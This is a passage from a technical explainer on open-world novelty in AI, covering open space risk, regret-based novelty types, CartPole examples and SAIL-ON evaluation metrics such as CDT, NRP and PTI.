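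If the designer shrinks the accepted region to the stretch from 2 to 6, open space risk falls from 1/2 to 0. The classifier now rejects the raccoon at 7, but it also rejects the dog at 7, and it still accepts the raccoon at 4.5. The total number of mistakes stays at three.

Six hand-picked pictures prove nothing about real classifiers. The change would help a lot if most of the pictures beyond 6 were raccoons. Whether they are is an empirical question, and the volume of a region does not depend on the answer.

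### What the generalization adds

The raccoon at 4.5 shows most clearly what the framework adds. Open-set recognition treats it as a mistake but has no term for the cause, whereas the framework classifies it as imperceptible, like the ginger cat at the flap. *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection* (2019) has a realistic version, in which both the known and the novel classes are dog breeds. If the classes are breeds, a new breed has a world dissimilarity of 1 from all the others, however familiar it looks, but if the only class is "dog", the same picture is not a world novelty.

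Boult and colleagues predict that novelty will be harder to handle wherever the two dissimilarities disagree. One of their examples is a dataset that gives a single label to a picture of several objects, especially when the label names a small object. A photograph of a sofa with a raccoon in the corner may be labeled "raccoon" but have the features of a sofa.

Time also matters more in the framework than in open-set recognition. The review by Jafarzadeh and colleagues defines an open-set recognizer as having the same known classes at every step, which is why the derivation kept the record fixed. Letting the record grow gives something close to open-world recognition. But in the framework, raccoons stop being a world novelty once a single raccoon is in the record, whereas an open-world system has to learn the class first. The two would match if raccoons entered the record only once the system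 had learned them.

The frequency of unknown inputs can change as well. Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* that the best accuracy an open-set classifier can reach depends on this frequency, so a system needs to detect when it changes. Suppose that one dog picture in 100 has a value near 7, and one raccoon picture in 10 does. If 1 percent of all pictures show raccoons, a picture with a value near 7 is about ten times as likely to show a dog as a raccoon. If half of all pictures show raccoons, the same picture is ten times as likely to show a raccoon, and the classifier should reject it. Open-set recognition judges pictures one at a time and has no term for this change. In the framework, the share of raccoons can be part of the world state, like the gray cat's visits per night.

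Other novelties involve no new class. Boult and colleagues' main example is CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The world state includes gravity, the strength of the push and any outside horizontal force. The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Even if a steady horizontal force appears, each observation may look ordinary on its own.

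Their observation dissimilarity for CartPole therefore measures how far apart two worlds' next observations are when both start from the same observed state and receive the same action, averaged over the states that occur in a run. With the pole upright and at rest, for example, adding a hidden horizontal force of 5 to a push of 10 in the same direction increases the cart's gain in speed by half, which shows in the next observation.

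This measure needs an action, and Boult and colleagues use the one an optimal agent for the first world would choose. Open-set recognition has no comparable action, because the label a classifier reports doesn't affect the next picture.

### What it gives up

A dissimilarity function compares one state with another, whereas the volumes in open space risk measure the size of a set of states. The framework even allows the world to be a finite list of items, which has no volume. So the framework lets us test whether a given state is novel, but in general it does not give a way to measure how large a set of novel states an agent accepts.

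Prijatelj and colleagues partly restore this. Their general unit is a measurable space, which is a set of states and a specification of which subsets can be given a size. A designer can then choose a measure and form the same ratio as before. If the measure is volume, the ratio is open space risk. If the measure is the probability of each input, the ratio is the probability that an accepted input is an ignored observation novelty. This is closer to what a user wants to know, but calculating it requires the distribution of inputs.

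The framework also lacks an objective. The open-set formula defines the best function as the one with the lowest combined risk, whereas the novelty types only sort outcomes. An agent that answers "unknown" to everything never ignores novelty, and ruling it out requires something like the formula's training-error term. Still, the open-set objective was never easy to use. According to *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), the challenge is to define open space and find a computationally tractable risk term. Geng and colleagues also say that open space risk is often hard to quantify because the unknown classes are absent from training.

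The provable bounds hold only in the special case of open-set recognition. If scores fall with distance from the training data, Bendale and Boult's theorem guarantees a threshold at which the region of novel observations the agent accepts as known has zero volume. The theorem has no counterpart for an arbitrary dissimilarity function, and it does not cover world novelty.

Hidden variables are a problem even for measures based on distance. Each picture could have a second feature, equal to 0 for all three training dogs, that the perceptual operator drops. A rule that accepts values from 2 to 6 has no open space risk on the line. In the plane, the same rule accepts a strip that extends far above and below the training data. About 91 percent of the part of the strip within 10 units of the middle dog is open space.

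Bendale and Boult state a second theorem, that controlling the risk after a linear projection also controls it in the original space, but it gives no useful bound in this example. They define the projected open space as the projection of every point in the original open space. Here that covers the whole line, including 3, 4 and 5, because the open space includes points far above each dog. Any classifier that accepts a stretch of the line therefore has a projected risk of 1. They also warn that a nonzero risk may grow exponentially with the number of dropped dimensions.

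*One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (Jang and Kim, 2020) adapted open space risk to neural networks by defining open space through the network's scores. An input that the network accepts as a member of a class lies in open space if its score is more than a margin $r$ below the score of every training sample of that class. The framework can express this with a one-sided observation dissimilarity, which is the training sample's score minus the input's score, or 0 if the input scores higher.

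Their definition makes zero risk easy to reach by setting a high enough threshold on the score, but it guarantees less. With the confidence $1/(1+e^{-x})$ from the earlier example, an input at 40 scores higher than every training dog, so it does not count as open space. Jang and Kim's networks have extra layers that can give the score a more complicated shape, but the definition still allows a high score far from the data.

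### Whether regret can take their place

Regret is how much an agent's loss exceeds that of the best available action. Suppose a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The total regret over the six test pictures is then 3, both before and after the designer shrinks the accepted region. Unlike open space risk, this total includes the raccoon at 4.5.

Assigning regret requires knowing that the input was a raccoon. Boult and colleagues write that the risk of an unknown state cannot be known until the state becomes known, and they assign regret only after the agent has acted. An evaluator who has the correct answers can do that, but a designer choosing a threshold before any raccoon has appeared can only minimize expected regret, which requires guessing what the unknown inputs will be like.

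Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, worked out what such a guess can achieve. They minimize

$$(1-\alpha)R_{k} + \alpha R_{u}$$

where $R_k$ is the expected loss on known classes, $R_u$ is the expected loss on unknown classes, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the unknown ones. Since there are no samples of unknown classes, they use an artificial distribution that is uniform outside the region of the known classes.

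On the line, let the known region run from 2 to 6 and the whole range from −6 to 14. The unknown pictures are then spread evenly over a length of 16 units. The original classifier accepts 4 of those units, so its expected loss on the unknown pictures is 4/16 = 1/4. Open space risk was 4/8, which has the same numerator but a different denominator. With evenly spread unknowns, expected regret is thus almost the same measure as open space risk, and it rests on the same principle of indifference.

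With this approach, Fang and colleagues also recover a guarantee. They prove that, under their assumptions, the error due to having only $n$ training samples shrinks at a rate close to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same order as in closed-set learning. The most important assumption is that the designer's family of functions includes one that separates known from unknown inputs perfectly. The uniform guess then need not be correct, because a classifier that makes no mistake anywhere in the unknown region makes none however the unknown inputs are distributed over it.

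The raccoon at 4.5 breaks this assumption because a dog is also at 4.5, and no function of that one number can separate them. Regret can therefore serve as an objective, with a bound, as long as unknown classes do not look like known ones. When they do, regret is still a good way to score a finished test, but the designer has to set the threshold without it.

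## Regret and the difference between relevant and nuisance novelty

Cat-flap software that sees a fox may mistake it for the dog and keep the flap locked, or mistake it for the cat and let it into the kitchen. The fox is an ignored novelty in both cases, and regret measures how much worse the second mistake is.

### Three kinds of regret

Boult and colleagues define the regret for one action at one time step as the difference between two losses:

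$$\mathcal{R}_{o,\mathcal{T}}(x_t, a_t) = \ell_{\mathcal{T}}(x_t, a_t) - \ell_{\mathcal{T}}(x_t, a_t^*)$$

Here $\ell_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the loss for the task, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $a_t^*$ is the best action given the same observation. This quantity is called observation regret. World regret, $\mathcal{R}_{w,\mathcal{T}}$, uses the world state instead of the observation, so it compares the agent's action with the best action given full knowledge of the situation.

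Suppose the flap's loss is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. The neighbors' ginger cat arrives, the sensor reads 25 and the flap unlocks. Anyone who knew the animal's color would have kept the flap locked, so the world regret is 1. An agent with only the reading has to go by how often each animal produces it. The AAAI paper does not specify how to calculate the loss when an observation fits several world states, but expected loss is a natural choice. If 99 of every 100 readings of 25 come from the gray cat, the expected loss is 0.01 for unlocking and 0.99 for staying locked, so unlocking is the best action and its observation regret is 0.

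The third kind, agent regret or $\mathcal{R}_{f,\mathcal{T}}$, is vaguer. Boult and colleagues remark that a poor agent may have a higher agent regret than observation regret, because observation regret should refer to an oracle or the best agent on the observed data. This does not quite fit their formula, which gives the best agent on the observed data no observation regret. The examples below follow the formula and apply it to whatever the agent did.

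Only an oracle with the ground truth can compute world regret. An agent can approximate observation regret, especially if someone gives it the right answers afterwards. Even then, it may find regret where there is none, because the best decision on limited data can turn out badly. For example, if the owner reports that the flap let in the ginger cat, the software might stop unlocking at a reading of 25 and shut out the gray cat, although unlocking was the right decision at that reading.

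Prijatelj and colleagues specify both regrets for handwriting. For transcription, world regret can be the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the agent's text. A perfect transcription has a distance of 0, so loss and regret are the same. Observation regret is whatever measure the agent's own model uses, such as a neural network's loss function. The evaluator needs the correct text to compute world regret, but the agent can often compute observation regret on its own.

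### Managed and nuisance novelty

A managed novelty is a world novelty with $\mathcal{R}_{f,\mathcal{T}} < \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. The fox that the flap classifies as the dog is a managed novelty. A nuisance novelty is one whose world regret and observation regret differ significantly. The ginger cat that the flap lets in is a nuisance novelty, with regrets of 1 and 0.

The world regret can also be lower than the observation regret. Suppose the software has lost its data and keeps the flap locked at a reading of 25, and the visitor happens to be the ginger cat. The world regret is 0 because the flap should have stayed locked. But keeping it locked was a poor decision for that reading, with an expected loss of 0.99 instead of 0.01, so the observation regret is 0.98.

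Boult and colleagues cross the eight combinations of novelty types with the two regrets, each of which can be above or below a threshold. This gives 32 cells. Their labels are the same whichever of the two regrets is the high one, so a single column can cover both kinds of disagreement:

| World | Observation | Agent | Both regrets high | Regrets disagree | Both regrets low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
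| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous with regret | Unanimous nuisance | Unanimous managed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored | Ignored nuisance | Ignored managed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Imperceptible | Imperceptible nuisance | Managed imperceptible |
| Yes | No | No | Imperceptible ignored | Imperceptible ignored nuisance | Managed imperceptible |
| No | Yes | Yes | Faux | Faux nuisance | Managed faux |
| No | Yes | No | Faux ignored | Faux ignored nuisance | Managed faux |
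| No | No | Yes | Faux | Faux nuisance | Managed faux |
| No | No | No | No novelty | No novelty nuisance | No novelty |

If the flap classifies the fox as the dog, the fox is now an ignored managed novelty. If the flap classifies it as the cat, both regrets are high, since the gray cat rarely produces a reading of 40, and the label is "ignored". The ginger cat that gets in is an imperceptible ignored nuisance. When a faulty sensor reads 90 and the flap locks out the gray cat, that is a faux nuisance, because staying locked was the best response to the reading even though the gray cat was actually at the door.

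Cases like the bottom row do occur, odd as they look. On the ginger cat's second visit, its first visit is already in the record, so there is no novelty of any kind. The flap still makes the same mistake, with the same regrets of 1 and 0, which makes the visit a "no novelty nuisance".

The table does not quite match the definitions. Managed novelty is defined as a world novelty with low agent regret, but the table also applies the label to faux novelties and uses the other two regrets. A more serious weakness is that "nuisance" covers both the ginger cat that gets in and the one that stays out by luck, so a count of nuisance novelties does not measure how much harm they did.

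### CartPole

Boult and colleagues work out only one example in full, the CartPole simulation. The world state contains these variables:

| Variable | Default |
|---|---|
| Gravity | 9.8 |
| Mass of the cart | 1.0 |
| Mass of the pole per unit length | 0.1 |
| Length of the pole | 1.0 |
| Force of a push | 10.0 |
| Horizontal force on the cart | 0 |
| Allowed cart positions | −2.4 to 2.4 |
| Allowed pole angles | −12° to 12° |
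| Time between updates | 0.02 seconds |
| Start time | 0 |

It also contains the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, which all start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The agent observes only these four. At each step it pushes the cart left or right, and its loss is 1 if the cart or the pole then goes outside the allowed range and 0 otherwise.

The simplest dissimilarity would be the ordinary distance between two world states. Boult and colleagues reject it because it depends on the choice of units and takes no account of how much each variable affects the outcome. It would also treat two runs of the same world as different if the pole started at a different angle. Their own measure, as described earlier, compares the next observations in the two worlds:

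$$D_{o,\mathcal{T}}(w, \check{w}) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| n_t(w) - n_t(\check{w}) \big\|^2, \qquad n_t(v) = \mathcal{P}\big(T(M(v, \check{x}_t),\, a_t^*)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the old world, $\check{w}$ is the new one, and $n_t(v)$ is the next observation in a world $v$. To compute it, the function $M$ puts the four values $\check{x}_t$ observed at step $t$ of a run in the new world into a copy of $v$. The transition function $T$ then advances the copy by one step, using the old world's optimal action $a_t^*$, and $\mathcal{P}$ keeps only the four observed values. The average is over all steps and different starting positions.

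The result is the average squared error of an agent that predicts the new world's next state as if it were still in the old world. The world dissimilarity has the same form without $\mathcal{P}$. Two runs of the same world have zero dissimilarity wherever they start.

Suppose the force of a push rises from 10 to 15. The pole is upright and at rest, and the agent pushes right. Under the standard CartPole equations, the cart would have a velocity of 0.195 and the pole an angular velocity of −0.293 in the old world, compared with 0.293 and −0.439 in the new one. The differences are about 0.098 and 0.146, and their squares add up to 0.031.

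If the push stays at 10 and a horizontal force of 5 acts to the right, the total force when the agent pushes right is again 15, so the squared error is still 0.031. When the agent pushes left, the total force is −15 with the stronger push and −5 with the horizontal force. Both differ by 5 from the expected −10, so the squared errors are still equal. By this measure, the two changes are almost equally novel.

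The measure still depends somewhat on units, because it adds squared velocities to squared angles. Expressing the angles in degrees instead of radians would multiply the pole's contribution by more than 3,000.

To measure performance, Boult and colleagues used a near-optimal agent that looks one step ahead. It simulates a push in each direction and chooses the one that should bring the pole closer to upright. In choosing, it gives the pole's angle a weight of 1, the pole's angular velocity a weight of 0.005, and the cart's position and velocity no weight. The agent does not adapt, so its simulation keeps using the old world's gravity, forces and masses even if they change.

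As expected, the dissimilarity grew with the gap between the true value and the agent's assumed value, both for the push and for the horizontal force. To the researchers' surprise, a wrong value for the push hardly affected performance over a wide range. Performance fell only at the extremes, where the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole out of range. They report that the agent also did just as well with a wrong value for gravity or the length of the pole. With a wrong value for the horizontal force, however, performance fell steadily as the gap grew.

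The reason is that the agent chooses only the direction of the push. Suppose the pole's predicted lean is 3 without a push, where 0 is upright and positive values are to the right, and a push changes it by 5. Pushing the cart right moves it under the pole and gives 3 − 5 = −2, while pushing left gives 8. The agent pushes right because −2 is closer to upright. If it wrongly assumes that a push changes the lean by only 2, it predicts 1 and 5, and still pushes right. Whatever strength it assumes, it pushes right whenever the lean without a push is positive. A wrong value for gravity alters that lean only slightly over 0.02 seconds, so it rarely changes the sign, and the agent usually pushes in the same direction.

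A horizontal force can change the sign of the lean. If a force to the right reduces the lean by 4, the lean is −1 if the agent does not push. Pushing right gives −6 and pushing left gives 4, so the agent should push left. An agent that does not account for the force still predicts 3 and pushes right. Boult and colleagues likewise say that if the force pushes the cart right, the agent should probably push it left.

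Two changes can therefore have almost the same dissimilarity but very different regret. A detector based on dissimilarity alone would flag both, though only one gives the agent anything useful to learn. To distinguish them, Boult and colleagues suggest taking an agent that is optimal for the old world and measuring its regret in the new one. A near-optimal agent can ignore the novelty if this regret is zero, but could do better by updating its model if it is positive.

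The notation $\mathcal{R}_{o,\mathcal{T}}(x_t, a_t^*)$ for this regret is confusing. In the loss formula, $a_t^*$ is the best action in the current world, and substituting it for $a_t$ would always make the regret zero. Here $a_t^*$ has to mean the best action in the old world.

The performance plots show average reward, which is 1 minus the average loss, instead of regret. The two differ when failure is unavoidable. With a horizontal force of 12 and a push of 10, the pole falls whatever the agent does. The loss is high, but the regret is zero because no other action would have done better, so this is a managed novelty under the definition.

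In the table's terms, a change in the force of the push in CartPole counts as a unanimous managed novelty if the agent reports it and an ignored managed novelty if it does not. World regret and observation regret are the same here because nothing hidden acts on the cart or the pole. They could differ if, for example, an invisible pendulum above the pole sometimes hit it.

Another example from the paper is a second cart and pole that the agent cannot observe and that have no effect on the first. If the second pole becomes longer, the world dissimilarity is above zero and the observation dissimilarity is zero, so the novelty is imperceptible. It is also managed, because neither world regret nor observation regret depends on the second cart. If the evaluator also requires the agent to report every change in the world, however, world regret rises when the agent fails to report the longer pole,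 while observation regret stays at zero. The same change is then an imperceptible nuisance novelty.

### Two meanings of "nuisance"

In SAIL-ON and related work, "nuisance novelty" usually simply means novelty that is irrelevant to the task. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid world in which agents gather materials to build a pogo stick. It classes novelties as detrimental if they hinder the task, beneficial if they help, and nuisances if they affect neither the agent's task nor its representation of the world. *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues, 2022), a presentation on SAIL-ON's military domain, advises avoiding nuisance novelty altogether.

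The two meanings can give opposite answers. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) describe an agent whose model has a maximum missile range of 50 km and which encounters a missile that flies 51 km. They consider this technically novel but unlikely to matter much, so they suggest that it might be a nuisance novelty, citing Boult and colleagues for the term.

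Suppose the jet passes 55 km from the launchers. If the range is 51 km, the jet is still safe and both regrets are 0. In the framework's terms, this is a managed novelty and not a nuisance.

If the range is 60 km, a missile destroys the jet. World regret is high, because anyone who knew the range would have kept farther away. But if the jet had observed nothing to suggest a longer range, 55 km was a reasonable distance, so its observation regret is about 0. The framework therefore classifies the 60 km missile as a nuisance novelty, even though the loss is serious.

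*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) uses both meanings of nuisance novelty in discussing systems that recognize what people are doing in videos. It first equates nuisance novelty with task-irrelevant novelty, such as a dancer's shirt in a color the system has never encountered, and later cites the definition based on regret. In one of its examples, something knocks over the camera, and the rotated picture makes the system keep reporting new activities when all of them are familiar. The paper describes this as low world regret and high regret for the predictor.

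That does not fit their own measure of world regret, which compares the system's predictions with the correct labels. A system that labels ordinary dancing "unknown" does badly on it. The earlier handwriting paper by Prijatelj and colleagues has the same problem. Its example of a nuisance is a stain that the agent reads as a character, but this misreading increases the error rate, the paper's measure of world regret for transcription. In both examples, the change has little relevance to the correct answer, but neither kind of regret measures that relevance. The rotated picture would not be a nuisance for Goel and colleagues either, because it changes the agent's representation of the world.

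The two meanings are closest when world regret includes a penalty for failing to report a novelty. The 2022 follow-up by Boult and colleagues, which uses a three-dimensional CartPole with moving balls, builds on this case. They write that the original model was imprecise and not operational, and they replace "significantly disagree" with a statistical test. Agent regret becomes the share of time the agent fails to keep the pole balanced. An agent is robust to a novelty if this share is within two standard deviations of a baseline agent's average in the normal world. The novelty is a nuisance if the agent is robust to it but world regret is more than two standard deviations from its own normal average.

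Suppose the baseline agent fails 20 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points. An agent is robust if it fails between 10 and 30 percent of the time. If it fails 22 percent of the time on a slightly tilted floor and does not report the tilt, the missed report raises the world regret, and the tilt is a nuisance novelty. Oddly, an agent whose failure rate drops to 5 percent does not count as robust under this test.

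Boult and colleagues tested four types of novelty, with 90 runs for each:

| What changed | Trials in which the agent was robust | Novelty detected |
|---|---|---|
| The balls themselves | 93% | 100% |
| The balls' actions | 46% | 100% |
| Relations | 99% | 3% |
| Interactions | 98% | 1% |

The relation and interaction novelties are classified as nuisances. The agent was nearly as robust to changes in the balls themselves, but it detected all of those changes. If world regret rises mainly because agents fail to report novelties, a harmless change stops being a nuisance once an agent detects it. The label then depends on both the change and the agent, so an evaluator cannot reliably avoid nuisance novelties when designing a test.

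### Difficulties with regret

The formula needs the best action, which is easy to find in the original CartPole but rarely known elsewhere. Boult and colleagues allow the baseline to be the tested agent itself, but recommend a near-optimal one so that a bad algorithm does not set the standard. The choice of baseline can determine whether an agent counts as robust. Suppose a near-optimal baseline fails 2 percent of the time with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a weak one fails 40 percent of the time with a standard deviation of 10. An agent that fails 30 percent of the time is far from robust when measured against the near-optimal baseline, but comfortably robust when measured against the weak one.

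Regret also varies with the task. A new writer with clear handwriting may cause no regret in transcription but considerable regret in writer identification. Even for a single task, regret depends on what counts as a loss.

In one of their tests, Goel and colleagues added a chest containing all the ingredients for the pogo stick. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning kept a success rate of almost 100 percent when the chest appeared. If only failure counts as a loss, their regret was about zero. But if time counts, an agent that does not use the chest and gathers everything itself has regret, even though it is no slower than before. Further training changed these agents' average time by only about 3 units, compared with at least 61 for the other four changes tested, which suggests that the agents made little use of the chest. Goel and colleagues did not count the chest as a novelty for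 their two other agents, which adapt only when an action fails.

Timing is a harder problem. Scheirer (2024) writes in a set of slides, *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, that separating nuisance novelty from novelty that an agent must process requires a regret calculation. But an agent has to decide whether a novelty deserves attention before it acts, when it can only guess at the regret. Scheirer also lists choosing a regret threshold as an open challenge.

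A novelty can also cause no regret now and a great deal later. In CartPole, for example, suppose the agent pushes the wrong way at step 40, which makes the pole certain to fall at step 50. If the loss covers only the next step, both actions at step 40 have a loss of 0, so the regret is 0. At step 49, both actions have a loss of 1 because the pole will fall either way, so the regret is again 0. To count the avoidable mistake at step 40, the loss has to cover enough later steps to include the fall.

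Over longer periods, a novelty may stop being novel before it causes any regret. Suppose the enemy installs missiles with a range of 60 km in January, and the jets pass them at 70 km until June. The longer range causes no regret, so it is a managed novelty. In June, a new target forces the jets to fly within 55 km. By then, the experience tensor has contained the new missiles for months, so they are no longer a world novelty and the framework does not attribute the resulting losses to any novelty. An agent that had learned the new range in January would have been prepared. Boult and colleagues similarly conclude, from the nuisance novelties that their CartPole agent missed, that an agent in a world that may change can benefit from monitoring variables with no apparent bearing on its task.

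## Detecting, characterizing and accommodating novelty

Monitoring more variables helps only if the agent can act on the changes it finds. Researchers in open-world AI usually divide this work into three stages: detection, characterization and accommodation. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) defines the stages and applies them to an agent that has to craft a pogo stick in a Minecraft-like world.

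Suppose an axe appears among the trees. The agent detects the novelty when it recognizes that something is new. It characterizes the novelty by working out what kind it is, such as a new object, property, relation or event. It then accommodates the novelty by deciding whether the axe helps, hinders or makes no difference, and using or avoiding it accordingly.

### Where the stages fit in the framework

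In the framework, detecting a novelty corresponds exactly to the agent's state entering $\mathcal{N}$, as happens when the cat flap returns "unknown" for the fox.

The framework does not define accommodation, but its terms are enough to define it. Boult and colleagues let a learning agent change its recognition function or its state, so we can say that an agent accommodates a novelty if such a change lowers its regret on the novel states. Their CartPole agent, for example, could accommodate a steady horizontal force by correcting the value it assumes for that force.

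The framework has no operator for characterizing novelty. The nearest substitute is to add states to $\mathcal{N}$. The flap could have two states for novelty, "unknown, smaller than the cat" and "unknown, larger than the cat", so that each detection came with a rough description. But agent novelty depends only on whether the state is in $\mathcal{N}$. If the flap wrongly returns "unknown, smaller than the cat" for the fox, the fox is still a unanimous novelty, and nothing in the framework marks the error. The world dissimilarity cannot supply the right description either, because it is a single number. The fox's dissimilarity of 90 from the dog could come from height, color or both.

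Muhammad and colleagues formally define characterization for agents that reason in logic. Their agent has a knowledge base of facts and rules, and it predicts the result of each action. It detects a novelty when an observation contradicts the knowledge base or the prediction, or contains an unfamiliar kind of thing. To characterize the novelty, it removes the smallest set of facts that conflicts with the observation and derives what follows from the rest. For example, the agent knows that only material objects have a location in this world, so it infers that the axe is a material object. It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that it can break the axe and pick it up. It then accommodates the novelty by adding these conclusions to the knowledge base.

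The agent cannot derive the most useful fact, that chopping with an axe yields more logs, so it has to try the axe or ask someone. Part of the characterization therefore happens only after the agent has started to respond to the novelty.

### A theory built around characterization

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) gives characterization the central role. Its main example is a robot that greets hotel guests. When something unfamiliar enters the lobby, the right response depends on what it is. The robot should welcome a person with luggage and ask for a name, ignore a person without luggage, and tell staff about a dog.

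Liu and colleagues define novelty and response as a pair $(c, r)$. The characterization $c$ describes the novelty in terms of what the agent already knows, and the response $r$ is a plan of action based on that description. An agent that cannot characterize a novelty takes a default response, which for a self-driving car is to slow down. Sometimes the response is to learn what to do by asking a passenger, copying the car in front or using trial and error, though they acknowledge that trial and error is very dangerous on a real road.

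The robot also learns to recognize the new guest. It takes pictures, uses the guest's name as the label and adds the new class without retraining on the old ones. The steps resemble those of open-world recognition, except that the agent starts and manages them without engineers.

To detect novelty, the agent compares an input $x$ with the training data $D^i$ of each known class $i$, and counts it as novel if

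$$\min_i\ \mu\big(h(x),\, h(D^i)\big) \geq \gamma$$

where $h$ gives the agent's internal representation, $\mu$ is a novelty score and $\gamma$ is a threshold. This looks like the test for observation novelty, but it compares internal representations instead of world states. If the robot's vision system gives a new guest the same representation as an old one, the new guest is simply not novel. The theory has no separate world novelty that could show this to be an error, and Liu and colleagues refer readers to the framework for a more nuanced treatment. Their own contribution begins where the framework stops, with what an agent should do once it has noticed something.

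However, the agent needs a great deal of knowledge, and perhaps many classifiers, before it can describe anything new. In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) suggest reducing these requirements by working backward from the agent's possible responses. If a car can only slow down, stop or swerve, it needs to describe only what helps it choose among these, such as whether an object is moving and in which direction. One module of their agent discards irrelevant novelties, such as strange objects in shop windows. Another assesses risk before each response, which requires estimating in advance the kind of loss that regret measures afterward.

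They also describe a working chat interface that carries out typed commands. If it cannot fully interpret "turn off the light in the kitchen", it identifies the part it can interpret and offers a few likely meanings, such as switching the kitchen light off or on. It then learns from the user's choice. If its confidence in the partial interpretation is low, it asks the user to rephrase the command. This setting favors the theory because the user always knows the right answer and a bad guess leads only to another question.

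### How SAIL-ON scored its agents

SAIL-ON tested detection and accommodation with a standard trial, which Holder and colleagues outline and *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, describes in detail. An agent works through a series of instances, such as games or images, and so does a strong baseline agent with no means of handling novelty. At some point, without telling the agent, the evaluators introduce a novelty that lasts for the rest of the trial. After each instance, the agent reports its probability that a change has occurred, and a probability above its chosen threshold counts as an alarm. The evaluators repeat the trial many times, varying when the novelty appears.

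Every instance after that point counts as novel, no matter how many times the agent has met the same change. In the framework's terms, the evaluators freeze the experience tensor just before the change. A false alarm is then a faux novelty, and a missed instance is an ignored novelty.

Three metrics cover detection. Let $J$ be the set of trials, $a_j$ the number of alarms before the change in trial $j$, and $b_j$ the number after it. The share of correctly detected trials (CDT) and the share of trials with a false positive (FP) are

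$$\text{CDT} = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} \mathbf{1}[a_j = 0 \text{ and } b_j > 0], \qquad \text{FP} = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} \mathbf{1}[a_j > 0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The detection delay (FN-CDT) is the average number of novel instances that pass before the first alarm:

$$\text{FN-CDT} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} d_j$$

Here $C$ is the set of correctly detected trials, and $d_j$ is the number of novel instances the agent missed before its first alarm in trial $j$.

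Suppose an agent is tested in four trials. It raises its first alarm at the third novel instance in one trial and at the eleventh in another. In the third trial it never raises an alarm, and in the fourth it raises one before any novelty appears. CDT is 2/4 = 0.5, FP is 1/4 = 0.25 and the delay is (2 + 10)/2 = 6. The delay means little without CDT because it leaves out trials with no alarm, so an agent that detects only obvious novelties can have a very short delay.

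Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. Pinto and colleagues tested two agents on Angry Birds, with 10 to 20 normal levels in each trial followed by 100 novel ones. An agent that raised an alarm at every level would be right on at least 83 percent of levels, but its share of correctly detected trials (CDT) would be 0. In a less extreme case from their results, an agent had an accuracy of 0.93 but raised a false alarm in 16 percent of trials. In two other cases, accuracy was 0.35, but CDT was 44 percent in one and 74 percent in the other.

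Accommodation has two basic metrics, novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI):

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}}, \qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

$P$ is average performance on the task, such as the share of games won. The subscript $\alpha$ is the agent, $\beta$ is the baseline, and "pre" and "post" mean before and after the change. If the agent wins 0.6 of its games after the change, and the baseline wins 0.8 before it and 0.3 after it, then

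$$\text{NRP} = \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 0.75, \qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.3} \approx 0.67$$

The agent achieves three quarters of the baseline's original performance and wins twice as often as the baseline does now. An NRP of 1 means full recovery, and a PTI of 0.5 means the agent does no better than the baseline. SAIL-ON calculated both measures over all instances after the change and over the first 10 percent of them. It also calculated PTI over the last 10 percent.

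Readers need to check which formula a paper uses. Pinto and colleagues define NRP as the agent's later performance divided by the sum of that performance and the baseline's earlier performance. Under this definition, the same agent scores 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43, and full recovery is 0.5 instead of 1.

Neither metric measures regret, because neither compares the agent's actions with the best ones available. When failure is unavoidable, as in CartPole with a horizontal force stronger than the agent's push, NRP is low even though regret is zero. PTI avoids this problem by comparing two agents in the same changed world, but it doesn't show how well either performs. An agent that wins 2 percent of its games has a PTI of 0.67 if the baseline wins 1 percent.

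Results on one of the Angry Birds novelties show why an evaluator needs both NRP and PTI. The novelty made the game much harder, and one agent's NRP was only 0.12, where 0.5 is full recovery. Over the last ten levels, however, its PTI was 0.74, far better than the baseline. The agent performed about the same at the start and end of the novel levels, which Pinto and colleagues note can mean that an agent adapted at once or never adjusted.

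Pinto and colleagues reset each agent after every trial so that all trials test the same agent. Because each reset erases what the agent learned, their design cannot detect whether going through adverse events makes the agent better at handling them. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues call this property antifragility and argue, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, that a fully developed agent should have it.

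### Adapting without detecting

After three major evaluations, Holder and colleagues drew several lessons, two of which raise doubts about whether the first two stages help with the third. They report that an agent's performance after a novelty did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the novelty, and that characterization did not significantly improve adaptation, although the teams had developed methods for characterizing novelties. They do not give the figures behind these lessons, and they concede that hiding the novelties makes it difficult for reviewers to verify results.

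The finding about detection is easy to believe, because two kinds of agent can do well without detecting novelty. Robust agents, such as the CartPole agent with the wrong value for gravity, use a method that does not depend on whatever changed. Other agents adapt all the time. For example, a CartPole agent could update its estimate of the horizontal force after every push, whether or not there was evidence of a change. If a force appeared, its regret would soon be close to zero, but its CDT would be 0 because it would never enter a state in $\mathcal{N}$.

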